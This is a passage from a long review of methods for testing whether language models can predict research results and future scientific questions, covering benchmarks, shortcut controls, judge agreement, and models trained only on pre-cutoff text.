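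GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024, it scored 77%. The researchers describe the models without this extra training as no better than random guessing, but a model that guessed separately each time would score only 25%. This is because they asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times. A model that consistently preferred one method in each pair, for reasons unrelated to its quality, would score about 50%.

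Memory alone probably does not explain the 77% score, because GPT-4.1 had the same pretraining when it scored 52%. But the extra training may have taught it a pattern in published papers. Each comparison came from within a single paper, and researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones, so the model could have raised its score by choosing the newer method.

To test whether the system was simply choosing the newer method, Wen and colleagues divided the pairs according to whether the newer method had won, and accuracy changed little. They also checked 289 other possible cues, such as one method being more specialized or more mathematical. On average, the system scored 81.3% when a cue favoured the winner and 68.5% when it did not. These cues, or something related to them, probably helped, but the system did well without them. Training GPT-3.5 on the same pairs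 raised its score from 45% to only 53.7%, which is further evidence against a very simple shortcut.

The smaller tests are less convincing. On 45 pairs, the system got 29 right and a majority vote of five human experts got 22 right. That is a difference of about 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. On 33 pairs based on unpublished ideas, the system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The team also did not report how often the new idea beat the existing method, so always giving the same answer might have scored as well.

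In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public benchmark rankings. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. In the main test, the training and test methods came from the same rankings and years, so it was not a temporal holdout, and the small model could have learned which families of methods did well on a particular benchmark. Mule and colleagues report that some of its skill carried over to 705 pairs from other fields, with results from 2024 onwards.

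Descriptions need checking for results left in by mistake. In their data, a language model wrote the descriptions from the full papers and was told to leave out all results. The researchers compared every test description with its paper and corrected or removed any that still mentioned performance.

### Experiments that nobody had run before

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues avoided published results in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026). They reported on 288 proposed changes to programs for eight old competitions on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Three language models proposed and implemented the changes. The team then gave five models the program, its score and the change, and asked them to predict the new score. The team excluded 19 changes because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction.

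| Model | *R*² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

*R*² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. A slope below 1 means the model underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in the social science experiments.

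No model could have remembered the outcomes, because they were new, but participants have discussed for years which methods work in the competitions. One change, to a program that predicted whether a request for free pizza would succeed, added a column showing whether the giver's username was known. It improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96. The column's name suggests why it helped, since a request has a giver only if somebody bought the pizza. A model could infer this from the prompt or remember it from discussions of the competition.

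The team controlled well for base rates. In half the cases it asked for changes that would improve the score, and in the other half it asked for plausible changes that would worsen it, so always predicting an improvement would not work well. But this created another possible shortcut, because a model might recognize which kind of request had produced a change.

When asked for improvements, the three models succeeded 88%, 62% and 52% of the time. When asked for changes that would make the score worse, they accidentally improved it 15%, 15% and 27% of the time. These published percentages suggest that someone who knew only the purpose of each change would predict the direction correctly roughly 74% of the time, ignoring ties and failed runs. Opus 5.5 did better than this, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did not. The forecasters did not see the purpose, and guessing it from the text takes some of the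 same judgment as predicting the result. Still, a tester should report this baseline next to the models' scores.

Two further experiments suggest that the strongest models made some use of the evidence. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's *R*² from 0.35 to 0.49, and removing the code lowered the scores of the three best models. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

### One prediction from question to score

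One competition in this study is to write a program that identifies a dog's breed from a photograph. The score is log loss, which is lower when the program gives the correct breed a higher probability. The existing program fits a simple classifier to features of the photographs, then uses it to initialize the last layer of a neural network and continues training.

When asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the simple classifier's penalty on large weights ten times as strong. Its justification was that the program had 2,048 overlapping features and few labelled photographs per breed. The forecasters saw the task, the full code, the current score and the proposed change, and predicted the log loss.

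To compare competitions with different scoring systems, the team divided each change by the standard deviation (σ) of all the actual changes in that competition. The team reversed the sign where a lower score was better, so a positive number always means an improvement. The last column of the table contains the study's figures, and the log losses are invented to show the calculation with σ = 0.02.

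| | Log loss | Improvement | Improvement in σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing program | 0.5000 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5's prediction | 0.5258 | −0.0258 | −1.29 |
| Kimi K3's prediction | 0.5034 | −0.0034 | −0.17 |
| Actual result | 0.4800 | +0.0200 | +1.00 |

Both models wrongly predicted that a much stronger penalty would make the classifier worse. Opus 5.5, the best model overall, missed by 2.29σ, and Kimi K3 missed by 1.17σ. The predictions were reasonable, because a much stronger penalty often does make a classifier worse. They also match the purpose of the change, so a model that had only guessed this purpose would have made the same mistake. The team ran each change once, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

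### Matching controls to shortcuts

| Another way to get the right answer | Control | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Altered results have different wording | Train a simple text classifier, which uses only word counts, on the result sentences | It picks the original more often than chance on new items |
| Journals prefer positive results | Include null and unpublished results | Always predicting a positive result does about as well as the model |
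| The description contains hints | Use only the method, as written before the study | The score drops |
| The result circulated before publication | Search for preprints, talks and press releases, or run new experiments | The score is lower on results that nobody could have seen |

The description of a method can unintentionally reveal the result. If an abstract describes a second experiment to find out why a drug improved memory, the first experiment must have found an improvement. The original version of a preregistration or trial protocol is a safer source, because the researchers wrote it before they knew the result. Repeating the test without the method description also helps, as in the audit of cancer trials.

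A text classifier takes little compute to train and should be given exactly the same text as the model. When comparing pairs of methods, it could learn that the one with the longer description usually performs better. The tester has to train it on one set of papers and score it on another, because otherwise it can learn the vocabulary of individual studies.

Base rates need a separate check, even when a question's wording doesn't hint at the result. Suppose 80 of 100 published experiments found an effect. Always predicting an effect would score 80%. A model that correctly predicts 76 of the 80 positive results and 8 of the 20 null results would score 84%, only four points higher. Averaging the model's accuracy on the two groups (95% and 40%) gives 67.5%, compared with 50% for always predicting an effect.

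Publication bias also affects the answer key. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project covering economics, education, sociology and other fields. If a model predicts no effect and the original paper reports one that later fails to replicate, a test based on the paper marks the better prediction wrong. Large preregistered studies and replications make better answer keys, but there are fewer of them.

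Human experts' scores show how hard the questions are only if the experts receive the same information as the model. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the system had trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and could search for related papers, while the experts spent about nine minutes on each pair of methods. A fairer test would give both the same papers and show the experts some past examples with answers. Testers should also ask the experts whether they already know the study. Wen and colleagues did this and discarded three of 225 answers because the expert had read about both methods.

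## Predicting what a field will study and find next

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the question. In other tests, the model proposes a hypothesis or research question, and the tester checks whether later papers took it up. Researchers used this kind of test before language models existed.

### From fish oil to word vectors

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much. He relied on published papers and had no new data. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and blood vessels less prone to constrict. Others reported that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and over-reactive vessels. The two sets did not cite each other, and nobody had put them together. Researchers call the search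 for such links literature-based discovery.

In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson reported that a trial with 32 patients had supported the hypothesis. The trial's report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), describes a benefit only in patients whose condition has no underlying disease. At a follow-up test, 5 of 11 such patients taking fish oil no longer had an attack in the cold, compared with 1 of 9 taking olive oil. Groups this small are weak evidence, and a single confirmed hypothesis gives no success rate for the method, because nobody knows how many of its other hypotheses would have failed.

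Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues measured such a rate in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They used Word2vec, a program that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. They ranked materials by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. They counted a high-ranking material as a prediction if it had never appeared in an abstract with "thermoelectric" or a related word.

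To score the predictions, the team trained 18 separate versions, each only on abstracts from before a cutoff year between 2001 and 2018, so none could have remembered an outcome. Materials in the top 50 were on average eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. They were three times as likely as a random material with a calculated band gap, a property that most thermoelectrics need. The second figure better reflects what the vectors added, since any chemist would apply that filter.

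The score counts a material as a success once somebody studies it, whether or not it works. Of the top five predictions from abstracts before 2009, a 2012 paper showed one (CuGaTe₂) to be among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two others eight or nine years after the cutoff. Nobody had studied the last two by 2019, and they contain expensive or toxic elements. In a separate check of the physics, the team used existing calculations of the power factor, one component of a thermoelectric's performance, and found that the top ten candidates averaged 3.6 times the average for all candidates.

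### What counts as a hit

Current benchmarks also split the literature at a cutoff date, but they use language models to write the ideas and usually to grade them. The benchmarks differ from each other mainly in how closely an idea has to match a later paper.

In PreScience, Ajith and colleagues compare each idea with one particular paper. The benchmark has seven tasks. In the one closest to idea generation, a model receives the earlier works that most influenced a later AI paper and predicts that paper's title and abstract. A second model rates how similar the prediction is to the real title and abstract, from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, or 5.9 when it could also search the earlier literature. Submitting one of the influential works unchanged would have scored 4.3, only 1.3 to 1.6 points less. The team also chained several models together to simulate a year of new papers, which were less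 diverse and less novel than the real ones.

One of the test papers identified a direction in a model's internal activity that signals when a question has no answer in the given text. Given six earlier works, a GPT-5 agent proposed almost the same idea and scored 9. But one of the six was about unanswerable questions and models' hidden states, and another was about directions that separate true statements from false ones. The researchers cited these works because they already had the idea, so the list is an input leak. *Reconstruction* (2026), in which models recover an idea from a paper's bibliography, has the same problem.

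In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave models summaries of only two "parent" papers and asked for the main insight of a later paper that built on both. Their 17,000 examples come from eight fields. Gemini 3 Pro scored about as well as Qwen3-4B, a small open model that averaged 4.75 out of 10. After further training on this task, the small model scored 34% higher than Gemini. The training examples date from before July 2023 and the test papers from after it, but both models came out in 2025, and their original training data may include many of the test papers. The dates are also uncertain, because the team used the date of each paper's latest arXiv update. Part of the small model's gain may come from learning how the target summaries are worded.

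IdeaForecastBench, by Li and colleagues, counts an idea as successful if any later paper on the topic matches it. The benchmark combines 52 machine-learning topics with 12 monthly cutoffs, for 624 tests. In each test, a model reads papers from before the cutoff and proposes five ideas, and GPT-4.1-mini compares each idea with the ten closest later papers. GPT-4.1 proposed at least one matching idea in 49% of tests when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and in 76% when it first condensed recent papers into a paragraph. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95% with the same method.

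*Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries* (Chang, Ondov and colleagues, 2026) introduced ForeSCITE, a system that extends trends in the literature. It converts about three million conclusions from PubMed abstracts, dated up to March 2023, into vectors and sorts them into 407 topics. For each topic, it calculates the direction in which newer conclusions differ from older ones. It then moves the vectors of existing conclusions further in that direction and turns the results back into sentences.

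The team extracted pairs of biomedical terms from these sentences, such as a treatment and a disease. At ForeSCITE's best settings, about 2% of the pairs were absent from the earlier papers and appeared together in later ones. That is about 2,000 times the rate for random pairs of known terms (0.00095%), but only about three times the rate for random pairs that favour terms with many existing links (0.689%). Two terms can also appear together in a paper that finds no connection between them.

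Some hypotheses are specific. One was to treat synovial sarcoma, a rare tumour, with a particular kind of CAR-T cell (an immune cell engineered to attack cancer), and a study published in June 2026 found that this worked in mice. Two specialists judged 37 of 240 CAR-T hypotheses both new and plausible. However, GPT-5, whose training data extend past the March 2023 cutoff, had chosen those 240 from 1,465. Chang and colleagues also chose the examples they describe knowing the later literature, so those examples do not give a success rate.

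### The six steps of the astronomy backtest

Mao designed a backtest for research questions and applied it to the atmospheres of exoplanets, which are planets around other stars. It has six steps:

1. Choose a cutoff, here 31 December 2020. Mao recommends going back at least four years, to give researchers time to act on a question.
2. Generate questions from earlier papers only, and record which papers each question relies on.
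3. Freeze the questions before looking at any later paper.
4. Collect the later papers in a separate corpus, with a fixed end date.
5. For each question, retrieve the eight later abstracts closest to it in meaning.
6. Have a judge, here GPT-4.1, read the question with those abstracts and assign two labels.

One label records whether later papers answered the question, partially addressed it, posed it again without resolving it, or ignored it. The other records whether later work supported, weakened, refuted or did not test the question's premise, which is the claim it rests on. A refuted premise counts as a success because the question pointed to a mistake in the literature.

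A pilot used ten questions from a system described in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). Later papers engaged with all ten, so none was labeled "ignored". They answered two and refuted the premise of one.

### One question about a planet's water

The refuted premise was about HD 209458 b, a giant planet that passes in front of its star. During each pass, some starlight shines through the planet's atmosphere, where each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. Astronomers estimate how much of each gas is present by fitting a model of the atmosphere to the light.

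In *HD 209458b in New Light*, MacDonald and Madhusudhan (2017) used Hubble data and found much less water than the planet would have if its composition matched the Sun's. Three versions of their model, with different assumptions about clouds, all excluded the solar value with high confidence. The frozen question was whether the low value was a real property of the atmosphere or a product of the modelling assumptions, and the proposed test was to compare independent methods on the same data and on new data.

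Later researchers made such comparisons. *Methods for Incorporating Model Uncertainty into Exoplanet Atmospheric Analysis* (2023) found that the Hubble results depended strongly on the choice of model. Averaging over models still gave a low value, but the margin of error included the solar value. *Osiris revisited* (2025) added data from the James Webb Space Telescope and found a roughly solar share of heavy elements. With the Hubble data alone, its best estimate for water was still about 1/80 of the solar value. The paper attributes this to the lack of clouds in most of its models for those data. Clouds weaken the water signal, so a model without them needs less water to fit the same data.

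Mao says three independent analyses have refuted the low value. The field has moved away from that value. *The asymmetric limbs of HD 209458 b observed with JWST NIRCam F322W2/F444W* (2026) cites the near-solar result and a direct detection of magnesium silicate clouds. But "refuted" may be too strong for some of the evidence. In *A Detailed Investigation of HD 209458 b HST & JWST Transmission Spectra* (2025), the amount of water remained very uncertain even with Hubble and JWST data combined.

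The case illustrates the method well but is weak evidence of foresight, partly because hindsight could have entered in two places. The system's first draft assumed the low water value was correct. Before the questions were frozen, someone who knew the later literature rewrote the draft as a choice between two explanations, and Mao acknowledges that the refutation could not have been recorded without this change. The search for later papers also included extra queries about HD 209458 and the other objects in the questions.

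A much simpler method, asking whether the conclusions of highly cited papers would hold up, found the same refutation. The question about HD 209458 b identified a doubtful claim but did not predict which explanation was right, so the judge could have marked it as answered whichever one turned out to be right. Swanson's hypothesis, by contrast, made a prediction that a trial could contradict.

### Direct prompting against conflicts between papers

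Ten questions are too few to compare methods, so Mao built a larger version with 4,040 earlier papers, 5,754 later ones and 125 questions from each main generator. Two of the pilot's three main conclusions about the generators did not hold in the larger sample.

For direct prompting, GPT-4.1 read a sample of earlier abstracts and proposed the most valuable open questions. In the main alternative, a simple program first searched for conflicts, which were pairs of earlier abstracts about the same object where one reported a substance, such as water vapour, and the other reported not finding it. GPT-4.1 then only had to turn each conflict into a question. In a third version, a fixed template wrote the questions, without any language model.

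| Source of the questions | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted | Names a specific object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 96% | 15% | 0% | 5% |
| Conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% | 95% |
| Conflicts, worded by a template | 77% | 25% | 2% | 100% |
| Highly cited papers, template | 87% | 26% | 3% | – |
| Random papers, template | 73% | 11% | 0% | – |

The gap between 39% and 15% is 24 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance cannot explain it. Chance also cannot explain the gap in refuted premises, which is 16 questions against none.

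The cause of these gaps is less clear. Direct prompting produced broad questions, and almost none named a planet. The conflict method produced questions about one substance in one object, usually with two possible answers. A later paper can settle such questions more easily. GPT-4.1 might have done much better if the prompt had asked for questions in that form. Mao says that testing one prompting strategy with one family of models cannot show what language models can do in general.

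### Moving the cutoff past the model's training

GPT-4.1's training data run to June 2024, so they probably include many of the papers that answered the questions. To find out whether this helped, Mao repeated the test with cutoffs at the end of 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions from each generator per cutoff. The papers after the last cutoff appeared between January 2025 and June 2026, too late to be in the training data. The table shows the share of questions answered.

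| Source of the questions | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted directly | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Conflicts, worded by GPT-4.1 | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% | 31% |
| Conflicts, worded by a template | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% | 9% |
| Random papers, template | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 7% |

If memory had produced the answered questions, the rates should have fallen at the 2024 cutoff. They did not fall for either generator that used GPT-4.1, even though the last period lasted 18 months instead of four years. About 10% of the conflict questions that GPT-4.1 worded also had their premises refuted, both before and after the end of training. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect of memory, but it does not rule out a moderate one, because 5 refutations in 50 questions are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 22%.

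Mao also looked for signs of memory in the wording of the questions. Among the 125 questions compared, those from direct prompting were the closest in meaning to later abstracts, with an average similarity of 0.722. Mao interprets this as a trace of papers the model had seen. But the conflict questions, which the template generated without a language model, scored 0.721, so high similarity does not require memory.

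Mao concludes that the ability to anticipate research comes mainly from the conflicts in earlier papers, and that the model's contribution is to word them well. The four-cutoff results only partly support this. Conflict questions written with the template were answered 9% of the time, hardly more often than questions about random papers and no more often than those from direct prompting, which they beat only at the 2020 cutoff. Combining conflicts with a language model worked at every cutoff, but neither did well alone. The model may also have contributed more than wording, because when it rewrote a conflict from before 2024, its training data could have included the outcome and helped it sharpen the question. After the 2024 cutoff, its training data could not have included the outcome in most cases, but its lead over the template was as large as ever.

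### When the raters disagree

All these percentages depend on the judge's labels. To check them, Mao had 90 questions labelled by a non-expert and by a professional annotation team, neither of whom knew which method had produced each question. They agreed on 41–44% of the labels, and some of that agreement was luck. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

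A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 43% of items, and would agree on 31% if each assigned their usual proportions of labels at random. Then κ = (0.43 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.17, which is the value Mao found for the two human raters.

| Raters | κ for the question's outcome |
|---|---|
| Non-expert and professional team | 0.17 |
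| GPT-4.1 and professional team | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 and non-expert | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.60 |

The two newer models agreed with each other far more than either did with a person. Many researchers check a model's grading by asking a second model to grade the same answers. Here that check would have made the labels look more than three times as reliable as comparing them with a person's does. Li and colleagues also found low agreement in an earlier version of their benchmark, where eight people judged whether ideas matched papers and scored 0.135 on a version of kappa for more than two raters.

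Mao blames the labels more than the judge, since people disagree about when a question has been "substantially" answered. A figure such as 39% is therefore meaningful only in relation to the judge that produced it. A comparison between two methods can still hold if the judge makes similar errors on both, so Mao had two other models grade a random sample of 40 questions from each of four generators. Like the original judge, both applied the label "answered" to more of the conflict questions worded by GPT-4.1 than of the direct questions. One never used the label "refuted", so it could not confirm the difference in refuted premises.

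This support is weaker than it seems because all three judges were OpenAI models and could share a preference for sharply worded questions. The human labels cannot resolve this, because Mao chose the 90 questions to give each method a similar mix of outcomes, which removes the difference between the methods that needs checking. A better test would be to have several astronomers label a random sample of questions from the two main methods.

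In a more reassuring check, Mao gave the judge each question with abstracts retrieved for a different question. The share it labelled as engaged fell from 74% to 20%, so the judge's labels do depend on the abstracts, but any engagement rate should be compared with 20% rather than zero. The judge accepted the wrong abstracts most often when the question was vague.

### Broad ideas and popular subjects

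A broad idea is more likely to match a later paper. The question "How can we better understand exoplanet atmospheres?" would count as engaged in any year. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea was, without showing it any later papers. The most general group matched later papers 41% of the time, compared with 21% for the most specific. Qwen2.5's ideas were much broader than GPT-4.1's, which may explain some of its 95% score. Its lead shrank only slightly under a stricter matching rule, but broad ideas can pass that rule too, so the researchers could not say how much of the lead came from breadth. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scores each proposal by its best match among ten later papers, which could also reward breadth.

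Mao gives each question one point each for naming an object, stating something measurable and proposing a test that would decide between explanations. The outcome is worth 1 if later papers answered the question, 0.5 if they partially addressed it and 0.25 if they only posed it again. The adjusted score is the outcome value multiplied by the fraction of the three points the question earned. If later papers partially addressed both a broad question with one point and a specific question with all three, the broad one gets 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17 and the specific one gets 0.5.

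Direct prompting averaged 0.18 to 0.23 on this scale, slightly below the templates for random papers, and the conflict methods averaged 0.34 to 0.43. The adjustment helps expose vague questions but is less useful for ranking methods, because a template's fixed wording automatically scores some of the points.

Popular subjects also raise scores. Astronomers often return to well-known planets, so they will answer some questions about them regardless of the questions' merit. The random-paper questions measure this effect. Later papers answered 11% of them, and the 15% for direct prompting is not clearly better. Questions about highly cited papers reached 26%, partly because researchers try to check famous results. The citation counts included later years, which also makes that figure too high as a baseline.

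These baselines do not fully cover the conflict method. A planet that two papers disagree about is probably one that many astronomers observe, so somebody would probably have looked at it again anyway. A tester could control for this by adding questions that involve no conflict but concern the same planets and substances. If later papers answered those questions almost as often as the conflict questions, the popularity of the planets would explain most of the method's success.

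### Good ideas that nobody pursued

A question can also fail because nobody had the money, time or instrument to answer it. One of the pilot questions asked whether the Webb telescope would confirm predictions about carbon dioxide on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1. Mao notes that the same question would have counted as ignored if the telescope had launched five years later. Similarly, 98% of ForeSCITE's pairs did not count as successes, but Chang and colleagues point out that most of those hypotheses are untested and could still be true.

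A low score is therefore weak evidence that a method's ideas are bad. Comparisons between methods are also less reliable if one proposes quick follow-up studies and another proposes work that takes ten years. Mao's remedy is to fix the length of the period in advance and read the result as engagement within that many years, with the instruments then available. This makes the claim accurate but does not recover the neglected ideas. Other signals of success have similar limits. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether models can predict citations and conference awards in *Proof of Time*, and call such outcomes "imperfect proxies for idea quality".

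Mao has frozen 200 questions for later scoring, which avoids the problems of memory and hindsight but not those with the labels. The planned revision has fewer labels, conditions that a reader can check, and a minimum level of agreement between people before any model acts as judge. For HD 209458 b, "answered" could mean that a later paper measures the water abundance precisely enough to exclude either the solar value or a tenth of it. The generator could also be required to state which result it expects, making its question a prediction that can be wrong.

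## Models trained only on text from before a date

In the astronomy backtest, Mao had only indirect evidence that GPT-4.1's results did not come from memory of later papers. A date-limited model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch only on text from before a fixed date. If the texts are dated correctly, its training data cannot include any later outcome. The 18 sets of word vectors that predicted thermoelectric materials were simple models of this kind, as was the small neuroscience model that matched experts on BrainBench.

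An early cutoff also provides many more test items. A tester has only a few months of later results to use with current commercial models, but more than 95 years with a model trained on text up to 1930. However, a cutoff only keeps later text out of the training data. People who know the outcome still choose the questions and write the prompts, and the older text may contain something very similar to the later finding.

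### The main projects

The largest known model of this kind is talkie, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. They planned to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in the summer of 2026. The plan was still on their website in September, and there was no public sign of the model by early December.

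Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), a different team from BrainBench's, trained TypewriterLM on text up to 1913, mostly books from Harvard's library, in *A Language Model from 1913*. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, from a project called Machina Mirabilis, uses text from before 1900. Hla's model card *GPT-1905*, published under the username mhla, describes a version whose training text stops just before Einstein's first papers on relativity. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three small models on Polish text for about $104.

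These historical models are no use for a test on arXiv or the Protein Data Bank, because they lack a century of scientific vocabulary. *SciTBERT* (Gebhart and Funk, 2026) describes 13 separate models with much later cutoffs, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on scientific papers, US patent applications and educational web pages. These models are encoders, which turn a document into a vector instead of writing answers. A tester could use the 2018 model's vectors in a simple classifier to predict which papers from 2018 later became influential, as long as the classifier's own training examples also stop in 2018.

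| Model | Text | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| GPT-1900 | English, before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion |
| GPT-1905 | English, before 1905 | 3.29 billion | about 40 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion |
| SciTBERT | Papers, patents and web pages, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2025 | 149 million each | Varies by year |

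For questions that need a written answer, Kocur lists two families of small models with recent cutoffs. ChronoGPT has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has twelve models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters.

### Dating the documents

These models are "contamination-free by construction", as Levine and colleagues call them, only if every document has the right date. Library catalogues contain mistakes, and a modern reprint of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes.

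Kocur's audit shows that a date field guarantees little. The corpus came from documents that catalogues dated between 1800 and 1918. Among 3,978 of them from outside the Polish digital libraries, Kocur found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions and 27 user uploads with no statement of rights. Filtering by date had caught none of these 40. Another source, a library of transcribed literature, files works by literary period, so 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s stayed in the corpus.

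Modern archives have their own dating problems, and SciTBERT is vulnerable to some of them. Gebhart and Funk took the papers from 2026 snapshots and dated them by year of publication. They dated patent text by year of application, but US applications usually become public about 18 months after filing. The 2015 model was therefore trained on descriptions of inventions that outsiders could not read about until 2016 or 2017. Gebhart and Funk describe each model as one that a researcher with immediate access to all the sources could have trained at the end of the year, which is a looser standard than requiring the text to be public by then.

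### Filtering out anachronisms

Developers also search the text itself for signs of a later date. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for anachronistic word sequences and removes whole documents. Luo and colleagues deleted library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits that people had later added to old books.

To find later text, Kocur searched for words such as "gestapo", for ISBN numbers and for years after 1918. Such a simple list causes many false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, a loan from 1908 ran until 1968, and scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia. Kocur therefore combined weak signals, removing a document that mentioned two post-1918 years only if at least 80% of certain words in it also had the spelling that became standard after 1918.

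Kocur estimates that, after all this, later texts from the library of transcribed literature still make up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus. In a corpus the size of talkie's, even 0.04% would be about 100 million tokens, or roughly a thousand books.

### A tokenizer from the right period

The tokenizer can leak information about the future before the model's training begins. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, so common words end up as one token. A tokenizer trained on modern text might have a single token for "television", while one trained on text from before 1913 would split it into pieces. The modern tokenizer's vocabulary would in effect reveal which words later became common.

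Luo and colleagues trained a new tokenizer on their historical corpus, and Gebhart and Funk trained one for every year. Gebhart and Funk also removed a leak specific to scientific papers. Developers often train encoders to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other or are close in the citation network. If the network includes later citations, a paper's vector can reflect a connection that nobody had noticed when the paper appeared. The SciTBERT models trained on citations use a link only if both documents existed by the end of the model's year. For 2025, this gives 642 million links between about 36 million papers and patents.

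### Learning to converse without modern examples

The post-training examples that teach a model to answer questions normally come from people or other models, and either source would introduce modern knowledge.

Levine and colleagues first made pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had talkie answer new prompts, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the answers, and trained talkie towards those judged better. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

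Training with the modern judge left an earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie "speaking in listicles". The judge could also favour answers that fit its knowledge of events after 1930, which would be much harder to detect than a change in style. Levine and colleagues hope to use their own historical models as judges in future.

Luo and colleagues used a stricter rule. An answer could contain only words from one historical passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the", and any numbers had to come from the passage. Software rejected every answer that broke the rule, but allowed small corrections for scanning errors and word endings. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself and produced 287,860 more question-answer pairs. A modern model still selected the best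 pairs, so it influenced what TypewriterLM learned, but it could not add modern words to the answers.

TypewriterLM could still converse despite the stricter rule. GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with GPT-1900's on 376 prompts and chose TypewriterLM's 46.5% of the time. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 had learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. The result is hard to interpret because TypewriterLM is more than twice as large as GPT-1900, and GPT-4o-mini, as a modern model, may favor answers in a modern style.

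### Leaks that passed the filters

When someone asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than two years after talkie's cutoff. The model also contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to misdated volumes of serials. The catalogue sometimes gave the year a serial started as the date of every volume, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. When asked about Czechoslovakia, the model gave 1918 as the year the country was founded. That date was in a later volume of *Mineral resources of the United States*, which began in 1882. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which was in the journal of the House of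 Representatives, a serial that began in 1789.

This mistake is especially serious for tests of science, because scientific journals are long-running serials. *Annalen der Physik*, which published Einstein's full account of general relativity in 1916, began in 1799. Under the same rule, the 1916 volume would count as an eighteenth-century text.

One way to look for leaks is to measure how well a model predicts descriptions of events from different years. For a description that takes up *b* bytes of storage and to which the model gives probability *P*,

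bits per byte = −log₂ *P* / *b*.

Luo and colleagues measured how much descriptions of 2,344 events from Wikipedia timelines surprised language models, with higher values meaning more surprise. For talkie's base model, the average rose from 1.14 for events before the cutoff to 1.61 for events after it. For TypewriterLM, it rose from 1.24 to 1.60. The rise is good evidence that most of the later text is missing from the training data, but a few leaks would not show up in an average. Part of the rise also comes from new words, which would surprise a model trained on older text even in a description of something predictable.

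A second test asked the models to explain 1,744 of these events and give the year. Under the looser of two scoring rules, an answer counted if it included at least one correct detail that was not in the question. The percentages are low for later events, but they also depend on how much the model can recall of anything it has read:

share of later events recalled = share of later events in the training data × recall rate.

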